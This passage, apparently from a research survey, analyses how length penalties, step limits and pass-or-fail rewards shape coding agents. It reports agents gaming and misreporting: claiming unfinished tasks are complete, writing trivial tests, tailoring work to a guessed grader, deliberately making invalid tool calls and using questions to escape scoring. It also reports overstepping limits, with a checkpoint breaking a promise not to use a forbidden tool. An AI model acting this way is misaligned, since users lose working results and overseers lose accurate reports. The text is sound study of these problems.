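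However, these participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so they couldn't save time by accepting the first draft and leaving. Questions therefore probably seemed less of a burden to them than they would to someone who hands a task to a coding agent and returns an hour later. For that kind of work, it makes sense for the agent to ask early. In the freelance conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

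## What do length penalties, costs and step limits teach an agent?

Besides penalizing unnecessary questions, developers often train agents with penalties for the tokens, tool calls and turns they use, and limit how long an episode can run. These penalties can make an agent more efficient, but they can also teach it to skip a useful check or give up on a hard task, because a token count doesn't distinguish wasted effort from useful effort. What the agent learns depends on how large the penalty is and which attempts it applies to. Most research on these penalties uses reasoning problems, and there is little evidence from agents.

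### Why developers penalize length

Every extra token takes compute, adds to the price and keeps the user waiting. Longer responses also slow training. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains agents to judge code, reports that as responses grew longer, each attempt took more compute to generate and the system completed fewer of them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a commercial coding agent, counts the time and resources an answer takes as part of the developer's experience.

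Overlong reasoning can also stop an agent from finishing by filling the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) examined 200 agent sessions with a limited window and found that 102 ended because the reasoning in a single turn used up all the remaining room. Only two ended because the conversation had grown too long. At the last successful turn, the median prompt took up 17,800 of the window's 49,000 tokens, so most of the window was usually still free when the final reasoning began.

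### GRPO's bias toward long failures

Some of this length may come from the training method itself. In its original form, GRPO divides each attempt's effect on the model by the attempt's length. If attempt *i* has advantage A_i and ℓ_i tokens, each of its tokens gets the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}$$

Suppose two attempts fail, both with an advantage of −1. Each token of a 1,000-token failure gets a weight of −0.001, while each token of a 4,000-token failure gets −0.00025. Training therefore discourages the long failure less per token. Among successes, it favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger boost.

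Zichen Liu and colleagues identified this bias in 2025 and concluded, in a passage Kadam quotes, that it "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)." An agent's longer failed attempt can include more edits and commands, and so more chances to overreach, but this is an inference. Kadam knows of no study that directly measures even the simpler question of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

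*DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, removes the difference by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. *UloRL* (2025) gives the full formula, in which each token's weight is

$$\frac{A_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}$$

Every token in the group now has the same divisor, so training discourages each token in a long failure as strongly as each token in a short one. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) points out that longer attempts then have more total influence, in proportion to their length. When Cursor trained Composer 2, it also dropped division by length, citing the bias it introduces.

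### The main forms of penalty

Removing the bias doesn't reward a model for being brief, so developers often add a length penalty. The best-known penalties date from early 2025 and were designed for models that reason through a problem in one reply.

One form compares attempts at the same task. The Chinese lab Moonshot used it for its Kimi k1.5 model, with a bonus of

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

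where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct attempt receives λ_i, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest attempt to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong attempt receives λ_i only when it is negative, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

DAPO penalizes only attempts that come close to the maximum length. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) writes this kind of penalty in terms of a maximum length L and a buffer of width B:

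$$P(\ell) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le L - B \\ \dfrac{(L - B) - \ell}{B} & \text{if } L - B < \ell \le L \end{cases}$$

With a maximum of 20,000 tokens and a buffer of 4,000, an attempt of 15,000 tokens receives no penalty and one of 18,000 receives a penalty of 0.5. The penalty gives the model no incentive to be brief until an attempt passes 16,000 tokens, where the buffer begins.

A third form sets a target. In L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, the prompt includes an instruction such as "Think for *n* tokens," and the reward falls as the length moves away from *n*. In its simplest version the reward is

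$$r = \text{correct} - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) says the method is meant to keep responses brief and meet the target. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a recommendation model, objects that a model rewarded for hitting an exact length can reach it by repeating itself. It argues that training should penalize only reasoning beyond the necessary amount.

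For agents, tokens are only part of the cost. The simplest extension charges a fixed amount per tool call. Cursor combines several costs into one number x, a weighted sum of the tokens in the agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, plus the number of tool calls and turns. The penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where k and q set the curve's shape. The penalty keeps rising with x, but ever more slowly. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort cost 2, while three more units after the first 99 cost only about 0.3. Cursor's reason is that users notice extra effort most on easy tasks, and much less on a task that takes hundreds of tool calls.

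Other 2026 methods also try to avoid penalizing necessary work. Apriel-Reasoner weakens its length penalty on difficult problems. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), which trains software agents, penalizes individual turns. The penalty is up to 0.5 for a turn of more than 2,048 tokens and 0.5 for a tool error, but the total is capped at 0.25 per turn. It applies to the tokens of the penalized turn, in addition to a pass-or-fail reward for the finished patch. These two penalties give an agent no direct reason to take fewer turns. But if a crash the agent caused on purpose to reproduce a bug counted as a tool error, the penalty would discourage a useful step.

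Penalties can also shift effort elsewhere instead of reducing it. Cursor noticed during training that its model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and says it adds rewards for behavior when such habits appear. Cursor doesn't attribute this habit to the length penalty. But if reasoning tokens are penalized more heavily than tokens in a file edit, moving the reasoning into comments would reduce the penalty, and the user would get comments they didn't ask for.

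### When a penalty removes a useful check

Suppose an agent has repaired the date parser and could test it on a few written-out dates before stopping. The test raises the share of correct repairs from 90% to 92%, but the extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.03.

| | Chance of success | Charge for the check | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops without checking | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Checks first | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |

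Checking its work adds less to the agent's reward than the penalty for checking takes away, so training should gradually remove the check. The agent has then learned to underreach, though it is still able to check its work.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how much failures cost the user. Suppose a wrong repair costs $50 of a developer's time and the check costs 10 cents. If the check prevents two failures per hundred tasks, it saves $1 per task, ten times its price, and the penalty is far too high. The penalty might be about right for a user who wants a quick draft and will test it anyway.

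The form of the penalty matters too. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common version that charges only correct answers:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma\ell & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, and ignoring other penalties, checking first earns 0.92 × 0.97, or about 0.892, so the agent still drops the check. On a harder task, where the check raises success from 50% to 52%, checking earns about 0.504, slightly more than the 0.50 from skipping it, because the penalty applies only about half the time. A curve like Cursor's helps preserve a final check after a long session, when extra effort adds little penalty, but it penalizes the same check much more after a two-minute fix.

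As with deductions for edit size, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make even a tiny penalty decisive. Suppose the check still raises the success rate by two percentage points, but the penalty for running it is now only 0.0003, so it is clearly worth running. The agent makes six attempts at each task, three with the check and three without. In about 57% of groups, all six attempts pass, so their rewards differ only by the penalty. The formula turns that difference into an advantage of −1 for each attempt with the check and +1 for each without, so the attempts with the check total −3. In the remaining groups, where at least one attempt fails and the check's benefit can show up, they total only about +0.17 on average. Training would therefore remove the check, even though the reward it adds is more than 60 times the penalty.

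Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation, for essentially this reason. Without the division, the agent in this example would keep making the check with a penalty of 0.0003, but not with one of 0.03.

### What the agent learns from failed attempts

A length penalty can do the most harm on tasks the agent can't yet solve, because when every attempt fails, any penalty on failures is the only thing that determines the update. Here are four failed attempts at a hard task, with their rewards and GRPO advantages under three rules.

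| Tool calls before failing | 0.005 per call, every attempt | Kimi k1.5's rule | Charge on successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 → +1.34 | 0 → +0.82 | 0 → 0 |
| 20 | −0.10 → +0.45 | 0 → +0.82 | 0 → 0 |
| 30 | −0.15 → −0.45 | −0.17 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 40 | −0.20 → −1.34 | −0.50 → −1.63 | 0 → 0 |

The first rule teaches the agent to give up as fast as possible. Kimi k1.5's rule, if applied to calls instead of tokens, also favors quicker failures, though it gives the two quickest the same score. If the task needs 50 calls, both rules move the agent away from making enough calls to succeed. A penalty on successes alone has no effect here.

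At the extreme, a penalty can teach an agent to do nothing, which Li and Shi (2026) call the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They train agents for work such as phone calls and support tickets, and penalize specific bad actions, like making a call before completing a required step. When they removed the outcome reward and kept only a penalty, success fell to zero in every run, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They conclude that developers should penalize identifiable bad actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by not acting at all.

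Penalizing specific actions didn't make agents passive when they were still rewarded for the outcome. Li and Shi penalized destructive commands while training a 4B model on TerminalBench, a test in which agents use shell commands to complete tasks. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The success rate was about 10% in both cases, too low to show whether the penalty affected it.

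They didn't test length penalties, but a penalty per token or tool call breaks their rule because it applies equally to a destructive command and a test. Apriel-Reasoner reduces this problem by penalizing failed attempts for length only near the maximum, so an early failure earns no more than a moderately long one. It still applies the full penalty to attempts that reach the limit, to stop the model from using all its tokens without finishing.

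### What a hard limit rewards

A hard limit on tokens or steps works like a penalty that is zero until the agent reaches the limit and then cancels the whole reward. An agent that runs out of tokens or steps before finishing usually scores zero, even if it was close to a solution.

Suppose a thorough approach to a task succeeds 80% of the time when it finishes, while a quick one always finishes and succeeds 60% of the time.

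| Step limit | Thorough attempts that hit the limit | Thorough approach earns | Quick approach earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 30% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 100 steps | 10% | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Under the tighter limit, training favors the worse method. The limit also changes what the agent should do as it runs out of steps. If it has five steps left and two date formats are still broken, submitting a patch with a 20% chance of passing is better than continuing work it can't finish in time. This is sensible during training, but it becomes underreach if the agent keeps the habit in a setting where it could have continued.

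Developers disagree about what to do with attempts that hit the limit. DAPO found that penalizing them, its default, could punish sound reasoning just for being long. It tried excluding them from the update, and also designed the gradual penalty near the maximum. Excluding them removes the pressure to finish as well as the pressure to rush. Cursor saw no benefit from exclusion in small-scale tests and cites another group that found it made outputs grow too quickly, so it trained Composer 2 on those attempts as well.

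A step limit teaches efficiency when the agent can save steps without losing anything. Suppose an agent needs to read three files to fix a bug. It gets the same information whether it requests them one at a time or all at once, but requesting them together leaves more steps for the fix, so the agent runs out of steps less often. Cursor reports that its length penalty, which counts turns as well as tokens, led to this kind of parallel tool use.

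Cursor also let Composer 2 work past its context limit during training by summarizing its progress and continuing from the summary, several times if the task is hard. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training favors summaries that preserve what the agent needs later. An agent trained this way has less reason to hurry at the end of a context window, because the episode doesn't end there.

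### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

*Beyond the Verdict* reports the closest experiment to the dropped check. Its agents use tools over several turns, and one measure of their work is "hack success" (in programming contests, a hack is an input that breaks someone else's solution). With a penalty applied throughout training, the median response fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, the median number of turns from 10 to 7, and hack success from 62.3% to 59.1%. The paper's interpretation is that the penalty cut exploration short.

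To avoid this, the researchers switched the penalty on only for some phases of training and restricted it to attempts that met three conditions:

- The attempt earned a reward of at least 0.9 before the penalty.
- It was long compared with the best attempts in its group.
- At least a quarter of the group shared the top reward.

The first condition exempts failures from the penalty, and the third exempts rare successes on hard tasks, so the agent isn't penalized for effort on tasks it hasn't mastered. Compared with a run from the same starting point without length control, this version produced shorter responses and fewer timeouts, and it avoided a late drop in average reward.

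The experiment shows that an always-on penalty can reduce both an agent's effort and its success. However, success fell by only 3.2 percentage points, and the number of turns is only a rough measure of checking, since the agent may have dropped some turns that never helped.

On reasoning tasks without tools, *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often lowers performance. One of the two causes it gives is a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the problem. In a more extreme case described in the RecGPT report, a model under a fixed penalty on length went through a phase of answering directly with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, the model lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its answers tied to the input. The report notes that an answer can be short because the request was obvious or because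 the model guessed something popular without using the input, and measuring length doesn't distinguish the two.

Trained agents often stop early, but this is hard to trace to a penalty. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients, with up to 150 actions per case. In 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs (71%), the agent declared itself finished with required work still to do, while only 219 runs reached the action limit. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work, and agents often reported that the case was complete when it wasn't.

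Gemini 3.7 Flash used the fewest steps, about 46 per case, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit. Inkling reached that limit in 54% of its runs. A higher limit might help Inkling but is unlikely to help Gemini.

A model trained with heavy length penalties could stop early, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did, but so could one that doesn't know what else to do. The benchmark paper favors the second explanation. It concludes that agents mainly fail to find the route to a solution, and that the two models tested with a plan could usually carry it out. Many of these early stops are therefore probably failures of ability rather than underreach. An agent may also stop because it has passed the check it guessed was the one that matters.

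### Wrapping up when the context seems to be running out

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-documented case of an agent rushing to finish as it nears a limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the model ended tasks too early when it detected that its context window was nearly full. Some developers call this behavior "context anxiety."

When an agent's context window fills up, the software usually summarizes the earlier conversation so the same agent can continue, which is called compaction. In a post about building long-running applications, Anthropic says that compaction wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5. Its engineers had to clear the window and start a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work and the next steps. This fixed the problem but made each run slower, more complex and more expensive.

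Anthropic's engineers found that the habit had largely disappeared when they ran the same setup with Claude Opus 4.5, and they removed the resets. One possible reason is that Opus 4.5 had less information about how much context it had left, and without that information a model can't react to an approaching limit, whatever it learned in training. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only Claude models that track how much of their context window remains.

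Later evidence also suggests that showing a model its remaining budget affects its behavior. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that in very long sessions the model occasionally trims its own work, suggests a new session or offers to hand over a summary. This happens most often when the software shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown where possible, or else telling the model that it has plenty of tokens left.

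Other recent models sometimes stop early too, though not necessarily for the same reason. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that on complex tasks the model may describe its next step instead of taking it, or ask permission for something the user has already requested. It suggests an instruction that, among other things, tells the model not to stop because the session is long. Anthropic also lists early stopping in long agent prompts as a topic for Claude Haiku 5.5.

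These accounts describe the habit and how to work around it, but they don't trace it to a reward. Training under hard limits is a plausible cause, because an agent that can see its remaining budget would get more reward by submitting something before the budget runs out. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model under the same limit, showing the countdown to only one, and then giving both a long task with a countdown and more than enough budget to finish. If the limit taught the habit, the copy trained with the countdown should stop earlier.

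A long context can also make an agent stop early, even when it isn't concerned about limits. *LOCA-bench* (2026) varies how much text agents accumulate while they work, and finds that they become "impatient" as the context grows. In one example, an agent looking for a product retrieved only the first page of results, 100 items, and found no match. It assumed that it had seen the whole catalog and reported that no such product existed. The agent stopped because it had lost track of how much was left to search, not to save tokens, so a lower length penalty wouldn't fix the error.

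## Why do agents stop once an easy check passes?

*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a habit that Yuqian Fu repeatedly saw while training and testing large coding agents. The agents reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones, passed them and declared the task done, without covering edge cases or meeting the real requirement. With other kinds of deliverables, they similarly guessed what the user would accept and handed back something that barely met that standard.

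This is one practitioner's observation. Fu also says the habit tends to get worse as models become more capable, but gives no figures for that or for how often it occurred. Still, the incentive behind the habit is easy to work out, and other researchers have measured parts of the pattern.

### When a pass is the whole reward

If the tests for the date parser cover only numeric dates, a pass-or-fail reward gives an agent nothing extra for repairing written-out dates. The extra work can even lower its expected reward, because it sometimes breaks something the tests do cover. If the complete repair fails 2% of the time for this reason, and the partial repair fails only when the tests include written-out dates, then the partial repair has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of such tests is below 2%.

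| Chance that the tests include written-out dates | Partial repair earns | Complete repair earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The complete repair is the better choice once that chance exceeds 2%, or 5% if the extra work also adds 0.03 in length penalties. Occasional thorough tests could therefore teach an agent to finish the job, as long as it can't tell which tasks have them. If it can tell, perhaps from the wording of the task, it gets the most reward by doing the full job only where it expects a thorough test. It then treats work as finished when it would pass the check it expects, and it may keep doing so for users who run no tests.

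An agent that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass. Fu cites MONA, a DeepMind experiment in which an agent learned to write a correct but trivial test, such as one checking that an empty list produces an empty list. It then wrote code that did only what the test checked, so the code passed that test but did badly on held-out ones.

Even a good test suite doesn't check the whole job. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that code written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet could pass a project's tests and still lack adequate tests of its own. A reward for passing gives an agent no reason to add them.

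### Stopping early without a loophole

An agent could also make the tests pass by recognizing the exact date they use and returning the expected answer. This is reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole in the scoring. Fu's agents didn't do this, rewrite tests, or tamper with the reward. An agent that behaved like them on the date parser would honestly fix how it handles numeric dates, honestly test that fix, and stop there, so a monitor that looks for cheating would find none.

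An agent could also leave the parser half-finished because it misread the request, or because training taught it to stop whenever a test passes, without thinking about a grader. Researchers can test for reward seeking as distinct from both, because a reward-seeking agent would change its behavior if it came to believe that the grader rewarded something else, even if the user still wanted the same thing.

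### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents never describe how a model behaves, so the copies have no behavior to imitate.

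Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If R is how often a feature *f* appears in their code, G is the grader and D is the other party, the grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G \text{ prefers } f,\ D \text{ opposes it}) - R(G \text{ opposes } f,\ D \text{ prefers it})$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. To average over many tasks, the researchers use the difference in log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

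The second party is there to rule out the innocent explanation that the model writes comprehensions to please the user. A model that learns only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too. This kind of inference made the measurement unreliable in early experiments with one party at a time.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three neutral choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required training 36 copies of each checkpoint.

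The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better. The increase in the grader's gap was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on programming exercises in a more realistic agent setting, which are closer to the work Fu describes.

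The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. One copy's documents say that the grader rewards completing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents say the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

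| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion changed little. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. A second test that pressured the model to falsify a report showed a similar pattern.

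To check the method, the researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to the model's weak training rather than to the measurement.

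### How far the experiment supports Fu's explanation

Højmark and colleagues caution that the trend comes from a single training run and that most of the tasks were short and simple. They add that training on invented documents might change more than a model's beliefs, and that models don't always recall the documents during complicated work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one author also expects that the technique may stop working on more capable models, which could recognize the documents as false.

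A commenter there suggests that safety training might have made the model favor its developers. That is possible, but gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training and already tended to favor the grader.

The larger gap in Fu's argument is that the experiment didn't measure stopping. It shows that a model's behavior can depend on what it believes the grader rewards, and that this dependence grew during one training run, but not that agents believe their graders are shallow or that this belief makes them stop early. The broken promise is closer to overreach, since the model uses a forbidden tool to finish its task.

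Fu also cites an OpenAI finding that fits the explanation poorly. During a similar training run, the rate at which the model said it suspected it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests but stayed at zero on capability tests, which more closely resemble ordinary coding work.

The same method could test Fu's explanation directly. One copy would learn that the grader checks every requirement, and the other would learn that it checks only one example. In both cases, users would want everything done. If Fu's explanation is right, the second copy should leave more requirements unfinished.

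### Changing what the agent expects to be checked

Other researchers came closer to this in 2026, when they studied why models "task-game," or appear to complete a task without completing it. They asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to add an automatic check for type errors to a project and make sure its own change passed. The project already contained 258 type errors. In 69 of 100 runs, the model didn't fix them, usually because it had written a check that looked only at the files in its own change.

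The model took such shortcuts less often when the prompt said the check would be reviewed, but the drop was smaller when the reviewer was a simple text-matching script than when it was a senior engineer. With the script, the model often guessed which command the script would look for, included it, and arranged for the full check to run only in some cases. Much as Fu describes, the model was tailoring its work to its guess about the grader, but it was also evading an explicit instruction.

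In another task, the model had to make a chart program faster without changing its output. In one run, it changed the output and marked the work ready, after noting that the automatic test that would have caught the change was switched off. The researchers reran the end of that session many times with a notice that the test was back on, and the model stopped doing this. A notice that the test was still off had little effect. But in a different session, where timings were unreliable and the model had concluded that the program was fast enough, a notice that the test was back on didn't help. The model marked the work ready in 55 of 57 reruns with the notice and 73 of 96 without it.

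Expectations about the check can cause a model to cut corners, but they don't explain every case. Most of this evidence comes from one model, and the chart result comes from a single session in which the model did something it rarely does.

### How unsuccessful runs end

Agents that fail long tasks usually stop by choice. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine frontier models 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 steps and two to four hours allowed per step. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In a sample of final reports from failed steps, the agents described their work as follows:

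| Final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Complete, with no problem named | 52% |
| Names failing checks or missing features | 26% |
| No final report | 19% |
| Cites the time limit | 3% |

Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a page-layout program that passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered such layouts, compared with 22 hidden tests.

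*DeployBench* (2026) asks agents to set up the software behind research papers. Agents ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves and reported success in 60 of those. Three of the five models ran a meaningful check in every such failure, but it tested the wrong thing, was weaker than the real check, or missed a requirement.

These results fit Fu's account, but honest mistakes could also explain them. Zeng and colleagues point out that an agent's own test reflects its reading of the specification, so the test won't catch a misreading. Some agents named a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Those cases look more like underreach, though some of the agents may have run out of ideas.

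The results also give little support to Fu's claim that more capable models are worse. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, was wrong 26% of the time when it reported that a step was complete, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7, the weakest.

On smaller repairs, agents often keep working after a check passes. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked an agent, right after its first passing test, whether it would submit now. The agent said yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases. In most of the cases where it carried on, its patch would already have passed the hidden tests. Early stopping may therefore be a problem mainly on long tasks with many requirements.

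### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (October 2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 calls the broader problem agentic "laziness", which it defines as stopping work prematurely, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners. To limit it, Anthropic trained the model with exact information about how much of its context window it had used, so that it would learn to wrap up near the limit and keep working when the limit was far away. Anthropic says this worked, in combination with other changes, but gives no figures. It links this training to context limits, not to guesses about a grader.

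The problem persisted in 2026, when Anthropic staff who tried out Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly complained that it stopped early and hesitated too much. The model also sometimes told users to go to bed.

Anthropic has also looked for signs that its models think about graders. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader lowered the model's training reward, but Anthropic describes the effects on behavior as mostly superficial changes in style and presentation. Awareness of a grader is therefore less likely to have caused serious faults in that model, though Anthropic's description doesn't mention early stopping.

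### Do the proposed remedies work?

Hiding the tests isn't enough to prevent early stopping, because an agent that can't see them will guess what they cover. The tests also need to cover more than the agent expects and vary between tasks, so that guessing doesn't work. Anthropic uses altered, hidden copies of visible tests to catch code written only to pass the visible ones. It found such code on 3% of problems for Haiku 4.5 and 38% for the older Haiku 3.5. These rates measure a form of cheating in finished models, so they don't show whether training on varied tests prevents early stopping.

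Partial credit gives an agent a reason to meet the next requirement. If four attempts meet one, two, two and three of a task's four requirements, an all-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0, and the model learns nothing from them. A reward equal to the share of requirements met gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 under GRPO, which favors the most complete attempt. But partial credit can't reward a requirement that nobody listed, and a long list can encourage padding, as rubrics for medical answers did.

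In a related experiment, the task-gaming researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro six tests, one of which was wrong, so that only a cheating solution could pass them all. The model cheated more than ten times as often when the score was all-or-nothing as when it got credit for each test it passed. The model was already trained and was reacting to a scoring script it could read, so the result doesn't show what training with partial credit would do.

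In forced continuation, the software sends the agent back to work when it tries to stop. Fu says that even a crude loop helps a lot, but gives no numbers. *The Elastic Loop* reports the nearest measurement: LangChain raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score on the test Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the software around the model. The changes included verification and better context and time management, so the gain can't be credited to verification alone.

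Agents can also work for too long. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in successful runs, a median of 35–60% of the steps came after the first correct patch, and that later edits sometimes broke it. Agents that need outside help can get stuck in a loop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) found that 34.0% of agents in that position used up their whole budget, and that giving them a tool for handing the problem to someone else cut this to 6.7%.

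How the agent uses the extra time probably matters more than the time itself. When the same model passed a step in some sessions of Zeng and colleagues' benchmark and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. The main difference was that in the passing sessions, the agent checked its work against something it hadn't written. In one case, Opus 5.5 built an independent test program for a security protocol and fixed the bugs it exposed. A loop that prompts the agent to do this kind of check seems more promising than one that only prompts it to continue.

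Fu also suggests giving the model better examples to imitate. Developers could, for instance, leave out runs that end after a weak self-written test and keep those that check every requirement. Fu says this too helps a lot with the habit in practice, but again gives no figures.

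## Does correcting one tendency produce the other?

Correcting one tendency can produce the other, as Cursor found with its coding agent, Composer. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made for real users, and it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's editing rate was dropping steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

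Other corrections have gone better. Rewarding small models for making smaller edits greatly reduced how much their repairs changed, often with little drop in how many repairs worked. A correction seems most likely to produce the opposite tendency when it leaves the agent an easy way to avoid being scored.

### Training on users' reactions

Most coding agents train in simulated environments, but people are much harder to simulate than computers. Cursor therefore also trains its model Composer on real interactions with users. It releases a version, collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and checks the new version for regressions before releasing it. One cycle takes about five hours.

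Besides using questions as an escape, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. This worked because Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. It couldn't treat questions the same way, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

Cursor ran an A/B test of the live training on Composer 1.5, comparing results between users given different versions. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These results support live training as a whole, but they don't measure the effect of the change that stopped the excessive questions. An agent that edited only when it was sure of success might also improve the first two measures.

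Jackson and colleagues don't give the reward formula or the size of the A/B test. They blame the falling editing rate on a "quirk" in the reward that meant the incentive to ask never reversed, but they don't describe the quirk or the fix.

### When asking is a free way out

Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit costs 1 and a question earns 0. If the agent's chance of making a good edit is q, editing earns on average

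$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$$

This is negative whenever q is below one-half, so the agent does better by asking. The request may be clear but the task difficult, in which case no answer from the user would help.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for models that can either answer or abstain. If the penalty for a mistake is λ, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of success exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Raising the penalty for a bad edit from 1 to 3 would therefore raise the agent's threshold from 50% to 75%. This would prevent some bad edits, but the agent would also stop attempting tasks it could complete 70% of the time.

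A better approach is to let the user reply and then score the work that follows. The last column below shows the scores from this approach, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking the question.

| Request | Edit at once | Ask, always scored 0 | Ask, scored on the later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy (90% chance of success) | +0.8 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Clear but hard (40%, with or without a reply) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
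| Ambiguous (45%, or 90% after a reply) | −0.1 | 0 | +0.7 |

The agent asks about both the hard request and the ambiguous one when every question scores 0. If the score instead depends on the work done after the question, it asks only about the ambiguous request and would attempt the hard one despite a 60% chance of failure. A developer who doesn't want the agent to make that attempt would need to give some credit for openly stopping.

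The example doesn't fully explain what happened to Composer. Under these rewards, the agent would keep making edits that were more likely than not to succeed, so its editing rate should level off. A reward that penalized bad edits but gave nothing for good ones would keep pushing the rate down, because asking a question would then score higher than any edit with some chance of failing. Whether Cursor's reward had this flaw is unknown.

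Changing the size of the penalty may also have less effect than a developer expects. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which cancels out the penalty's size when a group has only two different rewards. In He and colleagues' training runs, few groups had all three outcomes (a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention).

They removed that division and trained a 4B model to follow a confidence target in the prompt, penalizing errors more at higher targets. They also scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. A method that kept the division produced almost the same behavior at every target.

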